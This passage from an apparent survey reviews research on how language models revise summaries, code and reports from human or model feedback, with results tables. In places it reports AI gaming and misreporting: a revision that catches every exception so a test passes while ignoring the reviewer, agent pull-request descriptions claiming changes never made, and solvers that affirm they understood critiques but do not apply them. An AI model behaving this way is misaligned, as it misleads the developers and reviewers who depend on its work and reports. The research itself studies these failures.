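Scheurer's annotators could write whatever they liked, but Liu and colleagues collected more structured comments, all about factual errors. Their annotators checked 2,561 short news summaries by the summarization model Pegasus and found errors in 71% of them. For each faulty summary, an annotator explained the error, wrote an instruction for correcting it, and corrected the summary with as few changes as possible.

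In one example, the draft said that the BBC had denied faking a scene of an iguana and snakes in *Planet Earth II*. The human commenter explained that the article never mentioned *Planet Earth II* and said to remove the title.

The researchers fine-tuned T0pp, a model with 11 billion parameters, to make such corrections. They also tried GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, without fine-tuning. Every reviser received the article and the draft. The table compares the revisions by how many words they shared with the annotator's correction and by an automatic estimate of how well the article supported them.

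| Text | Word overlap with the annotator's correction (0 to 100) | Accuracy score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged draft | 76.0 | 0.704 |
| T0pp, no comment | 77.0 | 0.835 |
| T0pp, explanation | 81.8 | 0.899 |
| T0pp, instruction | 88.7 | 0.904 |
| T0pp, explanation and instruction | 89.2 | 0.911 |
| GPT-3.5, no comment | 36.8 | 0.892 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction | 72.2 | 0.910 |
| Annotator's correction | 100 | 0.905 |

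T0pp's revised summaries were almost as accurate with an explanation of the error as with an instruction for fixing it, but the explanation led to summaries less like the annotator's correction. An explanation identifies the error without specifying a fix, so the model may choose a different fix from the one the critic had in mind. Critics therefore need to add an instruction only if they care how the error is fixed.

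GPT-3.5 produced accurate summaries but changed too much of the draft. Without a comment, it rewrote most of the text. With an instruction, it stayed much closer to the draft, but its revisions still shared fewer words with the annotator's correction than the unchanged draft did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble controlling its edits.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3.5, because T0pp had trained on about 700 of these minimal corrections. A low word-overlap score also doesn't prove that a correction is bad, because even different annotators' independent corrections of the same summary had an overlap of only about 72.

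Annotators also judged 100 of T0pp's revisions directly. By majority vote, 97% were more accurate than the draft and 91% followed the instruction. Some revisions therefore corrected the summary without fully following the instruction, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

Human instructions were much more useful than instructions from a model. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to write instructions, and annotators found 39% of them useful and another 31% partly useful. With the model-written instructions, T0pp's accuracy score was 0.859, only a little above its score of 0.835 with no instruction.

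### Finding the error before criticizing it

Most of the summaries that Liu and colleagues collected contained errors, so their reviser could assume that something needed fixing. In ordinary use, many drafts are sound. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, therefore split the work into three steps:

1. A small detector model compares each sentence of the draft with the source and flags any sentence that the source doesn't support.
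2. A critic model quotes the faulty words in each flagged sentence, explains the problem and suggests a replacement.
3. A reviser receives all the critiques together and edits the summary with as few changes as possible.

They tested the method on summaries of interview transcripts that were each about 50 words long, and on longer summaries of about 230 words. To find out whether the detail in the critiques mattered, they trained one critic to give only the faulty words and another to also explain the error and suggest a fix. Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, revised the summaries using each critic's feedback. GPT-4 then rated the accuracy of the drafts and revisions from 1 to 5.

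| | Location only | Detailed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in rating, interviews | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Average rise in rating, longer summaries | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Revisions rated above the draft, interviews | 13% | 16% |
| Revisions rated above the draft, longer summaries | 8% | 18% |

Detailed critiques did better on both sets. All the gains look small partly because the drafts already averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and the detector left many of them alone. The experiment can't separate the effects of the explanation and the suggested fix, since the detailed critiques always contained both.

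The critique mattered less for a stronger reviser. When GPT-4 revised the interview summaries, ratings rose by 0.53 with a critique and by 0.47 when it was told only that the summary contained an error. On the longer summaries, ratings rose slightly more without the critique (0.27) than with it (0.21).

#### How many requests the revisers carried out

Wadhwa and colleagues read 50 revisions of interview summaries from each of three systems. For each point in a critique, they checked whether the reviser had fixed the quoted words in the way the critic described.

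| Reviser | Points carried out |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 69% |

With only 50 revisions each, the difference between GPT-4 and Llama 3 could easily be due to chance. Llama 2 did clearly worse, although it is nearly the same size as Llama 3 and was trained on the same kind of examples written by GPT-4. Caution doesn't explain its failures, since in the summaries it changed, it added an average of 19 words to a text of about 53, while Llama 3 added five. But each reviser worked from its own partner model's critiques, so worse critiques may account for part of Llama 2's problem.

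A high score here indicates a better revision only if the critiques are correct. According to human annotations, only 54% of the sentences that the detector flagged contained an error, and it missed 36% of the sentences that did. The critic's prompt presented every flagged sentence as wrong, so the critic had to find fault with many correct ones. Some of the points that the revisers reliably carried out were therefore probably mistaken.

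### When a reviser deletes instead of correcting

Sometimes the reviser should delete a detail rather than replace it. The iguana scene really was from *Planet Earth II*, but the article didn't mention the programme, so the reviser had no supported title to put in its place. The two most common instructions Liu and colleagues collected were to remove information and to replace it. The paper contradicts itself on which of these went with invented details. A chart caption links them to removal, while the main text links them to replacement. One would expect annotators to remove invented details and replace misread ones. The corrected summaries were roughly 13% shorter than the drafts, judging by how much each compressed its article.

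Deletion is a problem when the reviser could have corrected the text instead. Wadhwa and colleagues describe their revisers' edits as adding correct information rather than merely deleting errors. That fits the short interview summaries, where Llama 3 replaced more words than it deleted. But in the longer summaries it changed, Llama 3 deleted an average of 42 words per summary, replaced 13 and added seven, shortening the text from about 234 words to 198. GPT-4 shortened these summaries by nearly as much, but it also replaced 55 words.

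The critics may have suggested some of these cuts. But of the 50 Llama 3 critiques that the researchers read, only about 12% suggested a deletion alone. If the critiques of the longer summaries were similar, the reviser often deleted text that the critic had suggested correcting.

Accuracy scores won't show this, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A grader therefore also has to check whether the revision still tells the reader what the faulty sentence was meant to. For the tenant's debt, "owes rent" would be accurate but would fail this check.

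### Longer documents

Recent experiments on revising papers and reports mostly use comments from models rather than from editors or peer reviewers. In *LLM-REVal*, language models reviewed research papers, and the researchers had the rejected ones revised using those reviews. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers.

These gains are weak evidence that the revisions followed the reviews. Model reviewers gave the scores, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model judge can overvalue polish. The researchers also revised only papers that had scored badly. Review scores depend partly on chance, so a second review would probably have raised the average somewhat even without any revisions.

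*APRES* (2026) describes a system that uses such scores to guide revision. One model reviews and scores a paper, another rewrites it, and the system passes the best-scoring version back for further changes. The system discards a revision that answers the review but scores lower, so it optimizes the score rather than faithfulness to the comments.

The rewriting model also has instructions to leave the experimental results alone and change only the presentation. This prevents it from inventing results to satisfy a reviewer, but it also stops the system from acting on requests for new experiments, which made up much of what D'Arcy and colleagues found in real peer reviews.

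*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a revision did what the critic asked. It examines research agents, which search for information and write long reports, and concludes that they are unreliable at revising those reports over several turns. The researchers mark a report against a list of criteria, pick a few that it fails, and have a model turn these into a natural-sounding comment. Because they know which criteria each comment is based on, they can check whether the revised report meets them.

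Other comments in the experiment concern only structure or style, and these test whether the agent keeps all its existing content. This is harder in a report than in a three-sentence summary, because an agent that reorganizes twenty pages has many more chances to lose a fact. A reader who asked only for clearer headings is also unlikely to check for missing facts.

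## Revising code from reviewers' comments

A developer can run a revised program to see whether it works, so revised code is much easier to judge than a revised summary. The usual check is a unit test, a short piece of code that calls a function with chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected output.

Running the code also gives the reviser information. If a program crashes or fails a test, the reviser may receive the error message instead of a human comment or along with one. The message reliably records what went wrong but contains little about what the developer wanted. A comment can explain this, although its author may be mistaken.

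### One function, two revisions

Suppose the school that is planning the museum trip uses this function to work out what each pupil pays:

```python
def cost_per_pupil(total, pupils):
    return total / pupils
```

The function should return 0 when nobody has signed up yet, and a test checks this:

```python
assert cost_per_pupil(300, 0) == 0
```

The test fails with the message "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". A colleague comments: "Check for zero pupils explicitly. Don't catch exceptions here, because that would hide bad data." (An exception is the error that stops a program, and code that catches it carries on regardless.)

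A faithful reviser would write:

```python
def cost_per_pupil(total, pupils):
    if pupils == 0:
        return 0
    return total / pupils
```

Another reviser might write:

```python
def cost_per_pupil(total, pupils):
    try:
        return total / pupils
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Both revisions pass the test, but the one that catches exceptions carries out neither of the colleague's requests. If a spreadsheet supplies the number of pupils as the text "30" instead of the number 30, the faithful revision stops with an error that someone will notice, while the other returns 0 and the school tells parents that the trip is free.

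A further test that supplies text and expects an error would expose the problem, but somebody has to write it.

### What an error message leaves out

An error message usually describes one failure, and the reviser has to infer the general rule from it. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) tested whether stating the rule helps. Models received one of two descriptions of the same failed test and had one chance to fix the program. One description gave the mismatch between the expected and actual output, and the other named the general property that the program had violated. For a faulty sorting function, the first would be "for 3, 1, 2 the result should be 1, 2, 3" and the second would be "the result must be in ascending order".

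Naming the property led to more correct programs on every benchmark, while reporting only the mismatch helped only modestly. People often state such properties when they comment on code, which may be one reason their comments help even when the reviser already has the test results.

Error messages can be enough when the faults are shallow. *RefactorAssist* (2026) describes a system that repairs refactorings, changes that reorganize code without altering what it does. Many of the faulty refactorings had missing imports or unbalanced brackets. At first, 68.4% of the refactorings passed their tests. A preliminary repair step raised this to 80.3%, and an agent (a model that can take actions such as editing files and running programs) raised it to 85.1% after one round and 93.4% after ten. Refactoring suits this approach because the original code already defines the correct behaviour, so the reviser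 doesn't have to guess what the code should do.

### Human comments on failed Python programs

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) examined whether a fairly small model could repair programs using human comments. An earlier version appeared as *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023). They used CodeGen-Mono, which has 6.1 billion parameters, and took problems from a set of 974 Python exercises for beginners. The model wrote 30 programs for each exercise, and for 321 exercises all 30 failed.

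For these exercises, annotators chose a failed program that looked easy to correct, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and corrected it with as few changes as possible. In the paper's example, a function should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them. The annotator points out this mistake in the comment and says to take every second element before adding. After checking the annotations, the researchers kept 195 sets of program, comment and correction. Each set took an annotator 27 minutes on average.

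| Reviser and comment | A single revision passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, comment on a different program | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Original model, correct comment | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Model trained to revise, correct comment | 19% | 47% |

The top row comes from a simple and effective control. Chen and colleagues shuffled the comments so that each program came with one meant for another program. If the model had been repairing programs by luck or by its own ability, shuffling the comments would have made little difference, but its success rate fell by about 70%. Irrelevant comments may have caused some of that fall by misleading the model, so a condition with no comments would have been useful.

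The researchers trained the separate reviser on examples from only 44 exercises and tested it on 128 others. It scored much higher than the original model, but some of that gain may come from practice at repairing this kind of program rather than from following comments better. The shuffled comparison can't separate the two because it used the original model. The reviser did steadily worse as a comment covered more bugs, which is consistent with the general difficulty of satisfying several requests at once.

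#### Human and model-written comments

Chen and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of CodeGen on the revisions that had passed, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done with summaries. It solved 36% of 100 other exercises at the first attempt, compared with 26% for CodeGen without this training. When InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote both the comments and the revisions, the trained model solved at most 25%. Using InstructGPT's comments on up to 200 exercises still gave worse results than using human comments, which numbered only 122 in total.

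InstructGPT replaced both the human critics and the trained reviser, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. But the researchers also read the comments and found that InstructGPT's were wrong or irrelevant more often than the humans' and addressed fewer of the bugs.

Here, tests rather than a model judge selected the revisions for training. A revision that ignored its comment but passed the tests, like the version of `cost_per_pupil` that catches every exception, could still be included in the training data.

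### Repairing a program or starting again

On most programming problems, writing new programs is a real alternative to repairing failed ones, though it was not on Chen's exercises, where 30 attempts had already failed. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared the two strategies using the same number of generated programs. For repair, a model wrote several programs, ran the tests, explained each failure and wrote a repair. If it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, the researchers compared the result with 20 new programs.

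GPT-4 gained little from repairing its own work on 300 problems like those in job interviews and programming competitions. Writing ten programs and repairing each once gave 1.05 times the success rate of writing 20 programs from scratch. Writing two programs and repairing each ten times gave only 0.97 times the success rate of writing 22 from scratch. More first drafts probably worked better than repeated repairs because a larger set is more likely to include a draft that is nearly right. The trends were the same when the researchers compared the methods by the amount of text generated, including the explanations.

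When a stronger model explained a weaker model's failures, the weaker model did better than it had with either fresh attempts or its own explanations. For GPT-4, the researchers used explanations from people. Sixteen participants commented on 40 of its failed programs, with two comments for each program, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each comment. It also wrote 25 repairs from each of two of its own explanations per program.

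| Difficulty | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human comment |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Human comments helped at every level, and their relative advantage grew with difficulty. But judging from the averages, only about six of the 40 programs were competition problems, so the fourfold advantage on those problems is uncertain.

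Only two of the participants' 80 comments contained Python or pseudocode, so they were rarely writing the code for GPT-4. The clearest difference was accuracy. On a quick reading, the researchers found obvious errors in 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations and in seven of the human comments. If inaccurate comments never led to a working repair, and accurate ones were equally useful whoever wrote them, the success rate with human comments would have been 73/48, or 1.52, times the rate with GPT-4's. The actual ratio was 1.58. Both assumptions are crude, but the calculation suggests that accuracy could explain most of the human advantage. Participants also suggested large changes slightly more often and sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

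The experiment leaves out what the human help cost, because Olausson and colleagues didn't record how long the participants spent on each program.

Whether repairing a program works better than writing a new one now depends heavily on the model. In Yen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made good use of test results, while Qwen3 Coder Flash often resubmitted the same program. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model repairs code.

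### Simulated novices and experts

Human comments are too expensive to collect for every model and every attempt, so some benchmarks have a language model write them instead. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to imitate programmers with different levels of expertise. The simulated novice mostly restates the error messages in words and may suggest a wrong fix. The simulated expert compares the draft with a correct solution, then explains where the fault is and how to repair it.

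The reviser always receives any errors from compilation, the step that checks whether the code is well formed. It may also receive results from some, all or none of the tests, and a comment from the novice, the expert or neither, which makes nine combinations of feedback. The benchmark contains 1,140 Python problems, and a model has up to ten rounds to revise each program.

The table shows results for three models that received compilation errors and expert comments but no test results. The last column is a calculation that assumes no model broke a program that already worked.

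| Model | Solved before feedback | Solved after ten rounds | Share of initial failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8% | 55.2% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2% | 83.1% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 92.5% | 86% |

CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder are almost the same size, but DeepSeek-Coder repaired a much larger share of its failures. With the expert's comments, even CodeLlama solved more problems than the 51.1% that the best model of the time had solved in one unaided attempt. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because the expert had seen the solution and CodeLlama had ten extra attempts. Han and colleagues checked that the expert's comments didn't reveal the solution's code, but a description of the necessary changes can still tell the reviser much of what it would otherwise have to work out.

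Models ranked differently depending on the kind of feedback. Those trained on one combination of feedback sometimes struggled with others, so a high score with expert comments doesn't guarantee a high score with a novice's. The models that solved problems in the fewest rounds didn't always solve the most in the end.

Han and colleagues also made a cheaper version of their benchmark, in which every model revises the same CodeLlama drafts using saved comments. Its rankings correlated at 0.82 to 0.99 with those of the full benchmark. Using the same drafts also separates revising skill from drafting skill, as in Jiang and colleagues' word-count test.

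Simulated comments cost about 1.5% as much as human ones, but they resemble only one kind of human comment. GPT-4o always tries to explain why a program fails. Real reviewers also ask questions, express preferences and refer to code they assume the author knows.

### Comments in real projects

In most software projects, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it before merging it into the shared code. A comment may make sense only to someone who knows the rest of the project. For instance, after an agent changed one file, a reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function." The agent had to find that function in a file it hadn't changed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which includes this example, found that 6.5% of about 92,000 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change.

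*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Meta that proposes a fix when a reviewer comments on an engineer's code. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 64,000 comments paired with the changes engineers had made in response. On 206 carefully chosen comments, the model's fix exactly matched the engineer's 68% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. In the paper's example, GPT-4o carried out the reviewer's request but used an outdated function, whereas the fine-tuned model used the function that Meta's programmers prefer.

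When Meta introduced the system, engineers applied its fix for only 19.7% of actionable comments. Engineers may prefer to write a change themselves, so the drop from 68% doesn't mean that most of the other fixes were wrong. The test comments were also unusually clear. For an early set of training examples, two experts kept only the 2,900 of 5,000 pairs in which the comment asked for a change, gave clear instructions and matched the engineer's fix.

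Rates from other companies are hard to compare with Meta's because the companies count different things. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a system at Google, where developers used its edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments. That percentage is of all comments, including those that asked for no change.

#### How many comments an agent can resolve

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked revisions more directly in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* by turning reviewers' comments into tests. For example, one reviewer warned that a function would crash on the input `[1]`, so the test calls the function with that input and requires it to return "false". Each test had to fail on the original code and pass on the version in which the developers had addressed the comment. The researchers then gave Claude Code, a coding agent running on Sonnet 4.6, the code and the comment but not the test.

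| Stage | Comments remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from 671 pull requests | 1,313 |
| Specific enough to check | 595 |
| Converted into a working test | 481 |
| Test passed by the agent's revision | 234 |

Claude Code resolved 49% of the comments that had a test, even though all of them were specific and a human developer had already addressed them. Some of the failures may be due to flawed tests. Of the 234 tests that Claude Code passed, 82% inspect the text of the code instead of running it. If the tests it failed are similar, many would reject a good solution written in a different way. Two of the researchers checked a sample of tests and found some that covered only part of the comment and others that required one particular implementation.

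These 234 comments became a benchmark for automatic reviewers. Four review tools commented on the same pull requests, and Claude Code used their comments to revise the code. The revised code passed 20% to 32% of the tests, depending on the tool. The 100% score for human comments isn't a fair comparison, because the researchers had discarded every human comment that the agent failed to resolve.

Annotators judged 84% of a sample of 92 of the tools' comments to be useful, but many concerned different problems from those the human reviewers had raised. In 2023 the main weakness of GPT-4's explanations was that so many were wrong. For these newer tools, a larger problem seems to be that a valid comment may miss what the project's developers care about.

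*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found a similar mismatch with GitHub Copilot's automatic reviewer. Two Claude models received feedback on 24 pull requests that broke project rules. Copilot's comments didn't significantly change how often the models fixed the violations, but feedback from another tool, labelled CA in the paper, did. Copilot's comments were mostly about general code quality, and on five pull requests with no violations, each model still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

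### When a resolved comment isn't fixed

Code review websites let people mark a comment as resolved, and companies sometimes report the share of resolved comments as a measure of success. In one deployment, a reported 73.8% of an automatic reviewer's comments were marked as resolved. But people can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything, and a later change can undo a fix.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that reads a quantity from text. The function should reject zero and negative numbers, but the reviewer notices that it accepts −3.

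| Later version | Commented line has changed | −3 rejected | Fault fully fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reformats the code | Yes | No | No |
| The developer adds a check for negative numbers | Yes | Yes | No, zero still gets through |
| The developer moves a correct check to another function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer changes that function and zero gets through again | Yes | Yes | No |

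A system that treats a comment as resolved once its line has changed would give the wrong result for three of the four versions, and a test of the reviewer's example would do so for two.

Alenezi measured such errors on 441 faults in artificial histories of small Python programs. When a fault was still present, the changed-line rule counted it as resolved 72.9% of the time. Checks written from the review comment, and repeated when relevant code changed, reduced this to 13%. They also caught 88.3% of the faults that came back after a fix, while a system that stopped checking after its first success caught none. Because the histories were artificial, these figures show how badly each method can fail but not how often comments go unfixed in practice. Alenezi proposes a way to measure that in real pull requests.

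An agent's own account of its work is also weak evidence. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests. Some descriptions described changes the agent had not made. The study covers descriptions of whole pull requests, so the rate for replies to individual comments may differ.

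Discussions with agents can also be long without leading to many code changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. Related code changes were initially less common in reviews involving AI agents than in those between people. But a missing change doesn't prove that an agent ignored a comment, since some comments need only an answer.

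### New faults introduced by revisions

A model can resolve a reviewer's comment and still make the program worse. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), models revised code in response to reports from programs that look for errors, security flaws and poor style. About 5% of the revision rounds introduced a new security flaw. If each round independently had that risk, the chance of introducing at least one flaw over ten rounds would be about 40%, although a later round might remove it.

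Existing tests often miss such faults because they weren't written with the new code in mind. In an example from *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a program that reads messages from a tracking device needed one check that enough data remained, but the model added six. One of the extra checks can make the program skip the time in an incomplete message and then read part of it as the device's status. The program still passes every test because none of them uses such a message.

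Acceptance by the project's developers isn't strong evidence either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up software. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 14 changed what the program did on inputs its tests didn't cover. Many agent changes also get little scrutiny. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review.

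## Correct critiques that models ignore or apply only in part

A revision can fail because the critique was wrong or vague, so researchers need critiques that are almost certainly correct to measure the reviser's part in the failure. Two teams have run experiments with such critiques. One let the critic see the true answer, and the other used a program that counts words and checks for required phrases. In both, many models kept making errors that the feedback had described.

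### Critics who know the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, put each problem through a loop:

1. The solver, which is the model under test, answers the question.
2. If the answer is wrong, a critic receives the question, all the attempts so far, the correct answer and, where one exists, a worked solution. It explains which steps were wrong or how to reach the right answer.
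3. Software masks the answer wherever it appears in the critique.
4. The solver receives the question again, together with its earlier attempts and the critique of each, and gives a new answer.

The loop stops when the solver gets the answer right, or after ten rounds. The solvers included three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks: two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), three multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), and five-digit multiplication in decimal and in hexadecimal.

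How much the masking hides depends on the task. For the jacket problem, a masked critique might read, "Step 2 should take 10% of £60, which is £6, so the customer pays ___," which leaves the solver only a subtraction. But if a question asks who composed *The Planets* and the solver answers Elgar, the critic can mention that the composer was another Englishman, born in Cheltenham in 1874, and a solver that doesn't connect those facts with Gustav Holst can't work out the name. In the multiplication tasks, the software also masked the intermediate products, since otherwise the solver would only have had to add them up.

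For the Llama models, the researchers compared three kinds of feedback: a bare notice that the answer was wrong, a critique the solver wrote itself after seeing the correct answer, and a critique from a stronger model. Accuracy rose in that order, so the solvers made some use of the critiques' content.

#### The target and the plateau

The researchers compared each solver's accuracy with a target, which is the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the good feedback it received. Their analysis of errors gives no formula for this, but a natural reconstruction is

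target accuracy = final accuracy + (share of problems unsolved × share of those failures that are the solver's fault).

If a solver ends at 80% accuracy, and 70% of its remaining failures come from its own errors, its target is 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94%, so it falls 14 points short. Failures caused by a bad critique or a flawed question don't count against it.

Every solver levelled off below its target. The gap was 15 to 25 percentage points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about five to eight problems.

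The gap on GPQA may be smaller partly because its questions have four options. A solver that never repeated a rejected letter would reach the right one by its fourth attempt without understanding any of the critiques. Even random guessing that ignored earlier attempts would find the right option within nine retries about 92% of the time (1 − 0.75⁹). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so elimination doesn't help there. A high final score on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that the solver used its critiques. Failures on GPQA are more informative, because a solver that is still wrong after ten rounds must have repeatedly chosen options it had already been told were wrong, unless it gave no readable answer.

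### Is it resistance?

Dongwei Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, read the complete record of each failure by Claude 3.7 and sort the failures by cause into three categories.

| Task | Solver | Resistance to feedback | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | With extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
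| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | With extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | With extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | With extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the failures left at the end, so "100%" doesn't mean that the solver resisted every critique. Some rows probably rest on only a few problems (six out of seven would give 85.7%). On MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, poor critiques caused a quarter or more of the failures, even though the critic had the correct answer.

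"Resistance" is a misleading name for the main category. It covers every case in which the solver received adequate feedback and still failed to incorporate it accurately. This includes solvers that disregard the critique and solvers that accept it, redo the faulty step and get it wrong again. The instructions for o4-mini listed six categories, including one for problems too complicated for the model, but the published table has only three and doesn't show that one separately. Two people labelled 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. This agreement supports the labels as the researchers defined them, but it can't distinguish between causes that share a label.

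On some tasks, inability is the more natural explanation for a failed revision. A model that multiplies five-digit numbers without a calculator can make another mistake even after being told exactly where it went wrong. A masked hint about a composer doesn't help a model that never learned the relevant fact. But inability can't fully explain the failures on GPQA, because avoiding an answer letter already marked wrong requires no scientific knowledge.

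Other checks also suggest that difficulty isn't the only reason problems stay unsolved. Problems that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more likely to stay unsolved, and different models got stuck on mostly different questions. If the questions were simply too hard, there should be more overlap, although models also differ in what they know. On PopQA, success also didn't consistently depend on how popular the people and things in a question were, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages.

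#### What the solvers claimed

The researchers also asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view of the problem. The solvers answered yes to the first question more than 95% of the time and to the second more than 96% of the time, but then often failed to make the correction.

*Feedback Friction* interprets this as a failure of execution, in which the model understands and accepts the critique but doesn't carry it out. The answers support that reading only weakly, because both questions are leading and a model can answer yes whether or not it has understood. A better test would be to ask the solver to restate the error or choose the faulty step from a list. The answers do show that a model's assurance barely helps predict which critiques it will use.

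#### Confidence

The first version of *Feedback Friction* (June 2025) ruled out overconfidence as an explanation for models' resistance to feedback, but the revised version (September 2025) reports that confidence predicts resistance.

The revised analysis measures confidence by semantic entropy, which is low when a model keeps giving the same answer and high when its answers vary. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same final result. If P(*C*ᵢ) is the estimated probability of group *i*, the entropy is

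H = −Σᵢ P(*C*ᵢ) log P(*C*ᵢ).

If 48 of the 50 answers agree and the other two share a different result, H is about 0.17, taking simple proportions and natural logarithms. If five results are equally common, H is about 1.61. For each level of entropy, the researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the solver achieved:

improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy).

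The rate was close to zero where entropy was lowest and reached 0.4 to 0.8 where entropy was higher. The pattern appeared across tasks and models.

This doesn't show that confidence causes a model to reject critiques. The researchers sampled the 50 answers with the previous answer and the feedback already in the prompt. When nearly all 50 give the same wrong result, the model has kept its answer despite the critique, which is close to the failure that entropy is supposed to explain. A solver whose answers vary is also more likely to get the right one by chance, so higher entropy could go with more improvement even if the solver learned nothing from the critiques.

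#### Forcing the solver to try something else

To test whether more randomness might help a solver stuck on one answer, the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They set it to 0 in the first round and raised it by 0.15 in each later round. The two Llama 4 models produced more varied answers but barely improved, because most of the new answers were also wrong.

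A stricter method raised accuracy on the mathematics, trivia and multiple-choice tasks, but accuracy stayed below the target on all of them. In each round, the solver produced 25 answers. The software discarded any that it had already tried, then picked one of the remaining answers at random, or one of the original 25 if none remained.

That result is odd on GPQA, since discarding the rejected options should soon leave only the right one. A question could stay unsolved only if there were several rounds in which none of the 25 answers contained a new option (again leaving aside unreadable ones). So on a few questions the models seem to have been almost incapable of choosing the right letter, whatever the critique contained. Dongwei Jiang and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation for this, and they lacked the computing power to test whether further training would reduce it.

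### Feedback from a program

A critic who knows the answer can still write a poor critique. Haitong Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using a program as the critic. Their word-count test was one of three kinds of task in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*:

- In the length tasks, the text must have an exact number of words and keep three to five specified words or phrases.
- In the word tasks, certain words must appear, sometimes at a given position in the text or at the end of a given sentence.
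- In the sentence tasks, the text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid forbidden words or keep each sentence within a range of lengths.

There were 480 cases of each kind. After every failed attempt, the model received a full list of the remaining violations and could revise up to eight times. A case counts as solved only if a single draft meets all its requirements. The table shows ten of the 19 models.

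| Model | Length tasks | Word tasks | Sentence tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
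| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

With equally accurate feedback, the models' mean scores ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. These scores include first drafts that already met the requirements. Such drafts barely affect the length-task scores, because no model's first drafts succeeded more than 7.3% of the time, but they greatly affect the sentence-task scores. Claude Opus 5, for example, got 98.5% of the sentence tasks right before any feedback. Ministral 8B went from 28.1% to 28.8%, so up to eight rounds of correct feedback fixed only about 1% of its failed drafts.

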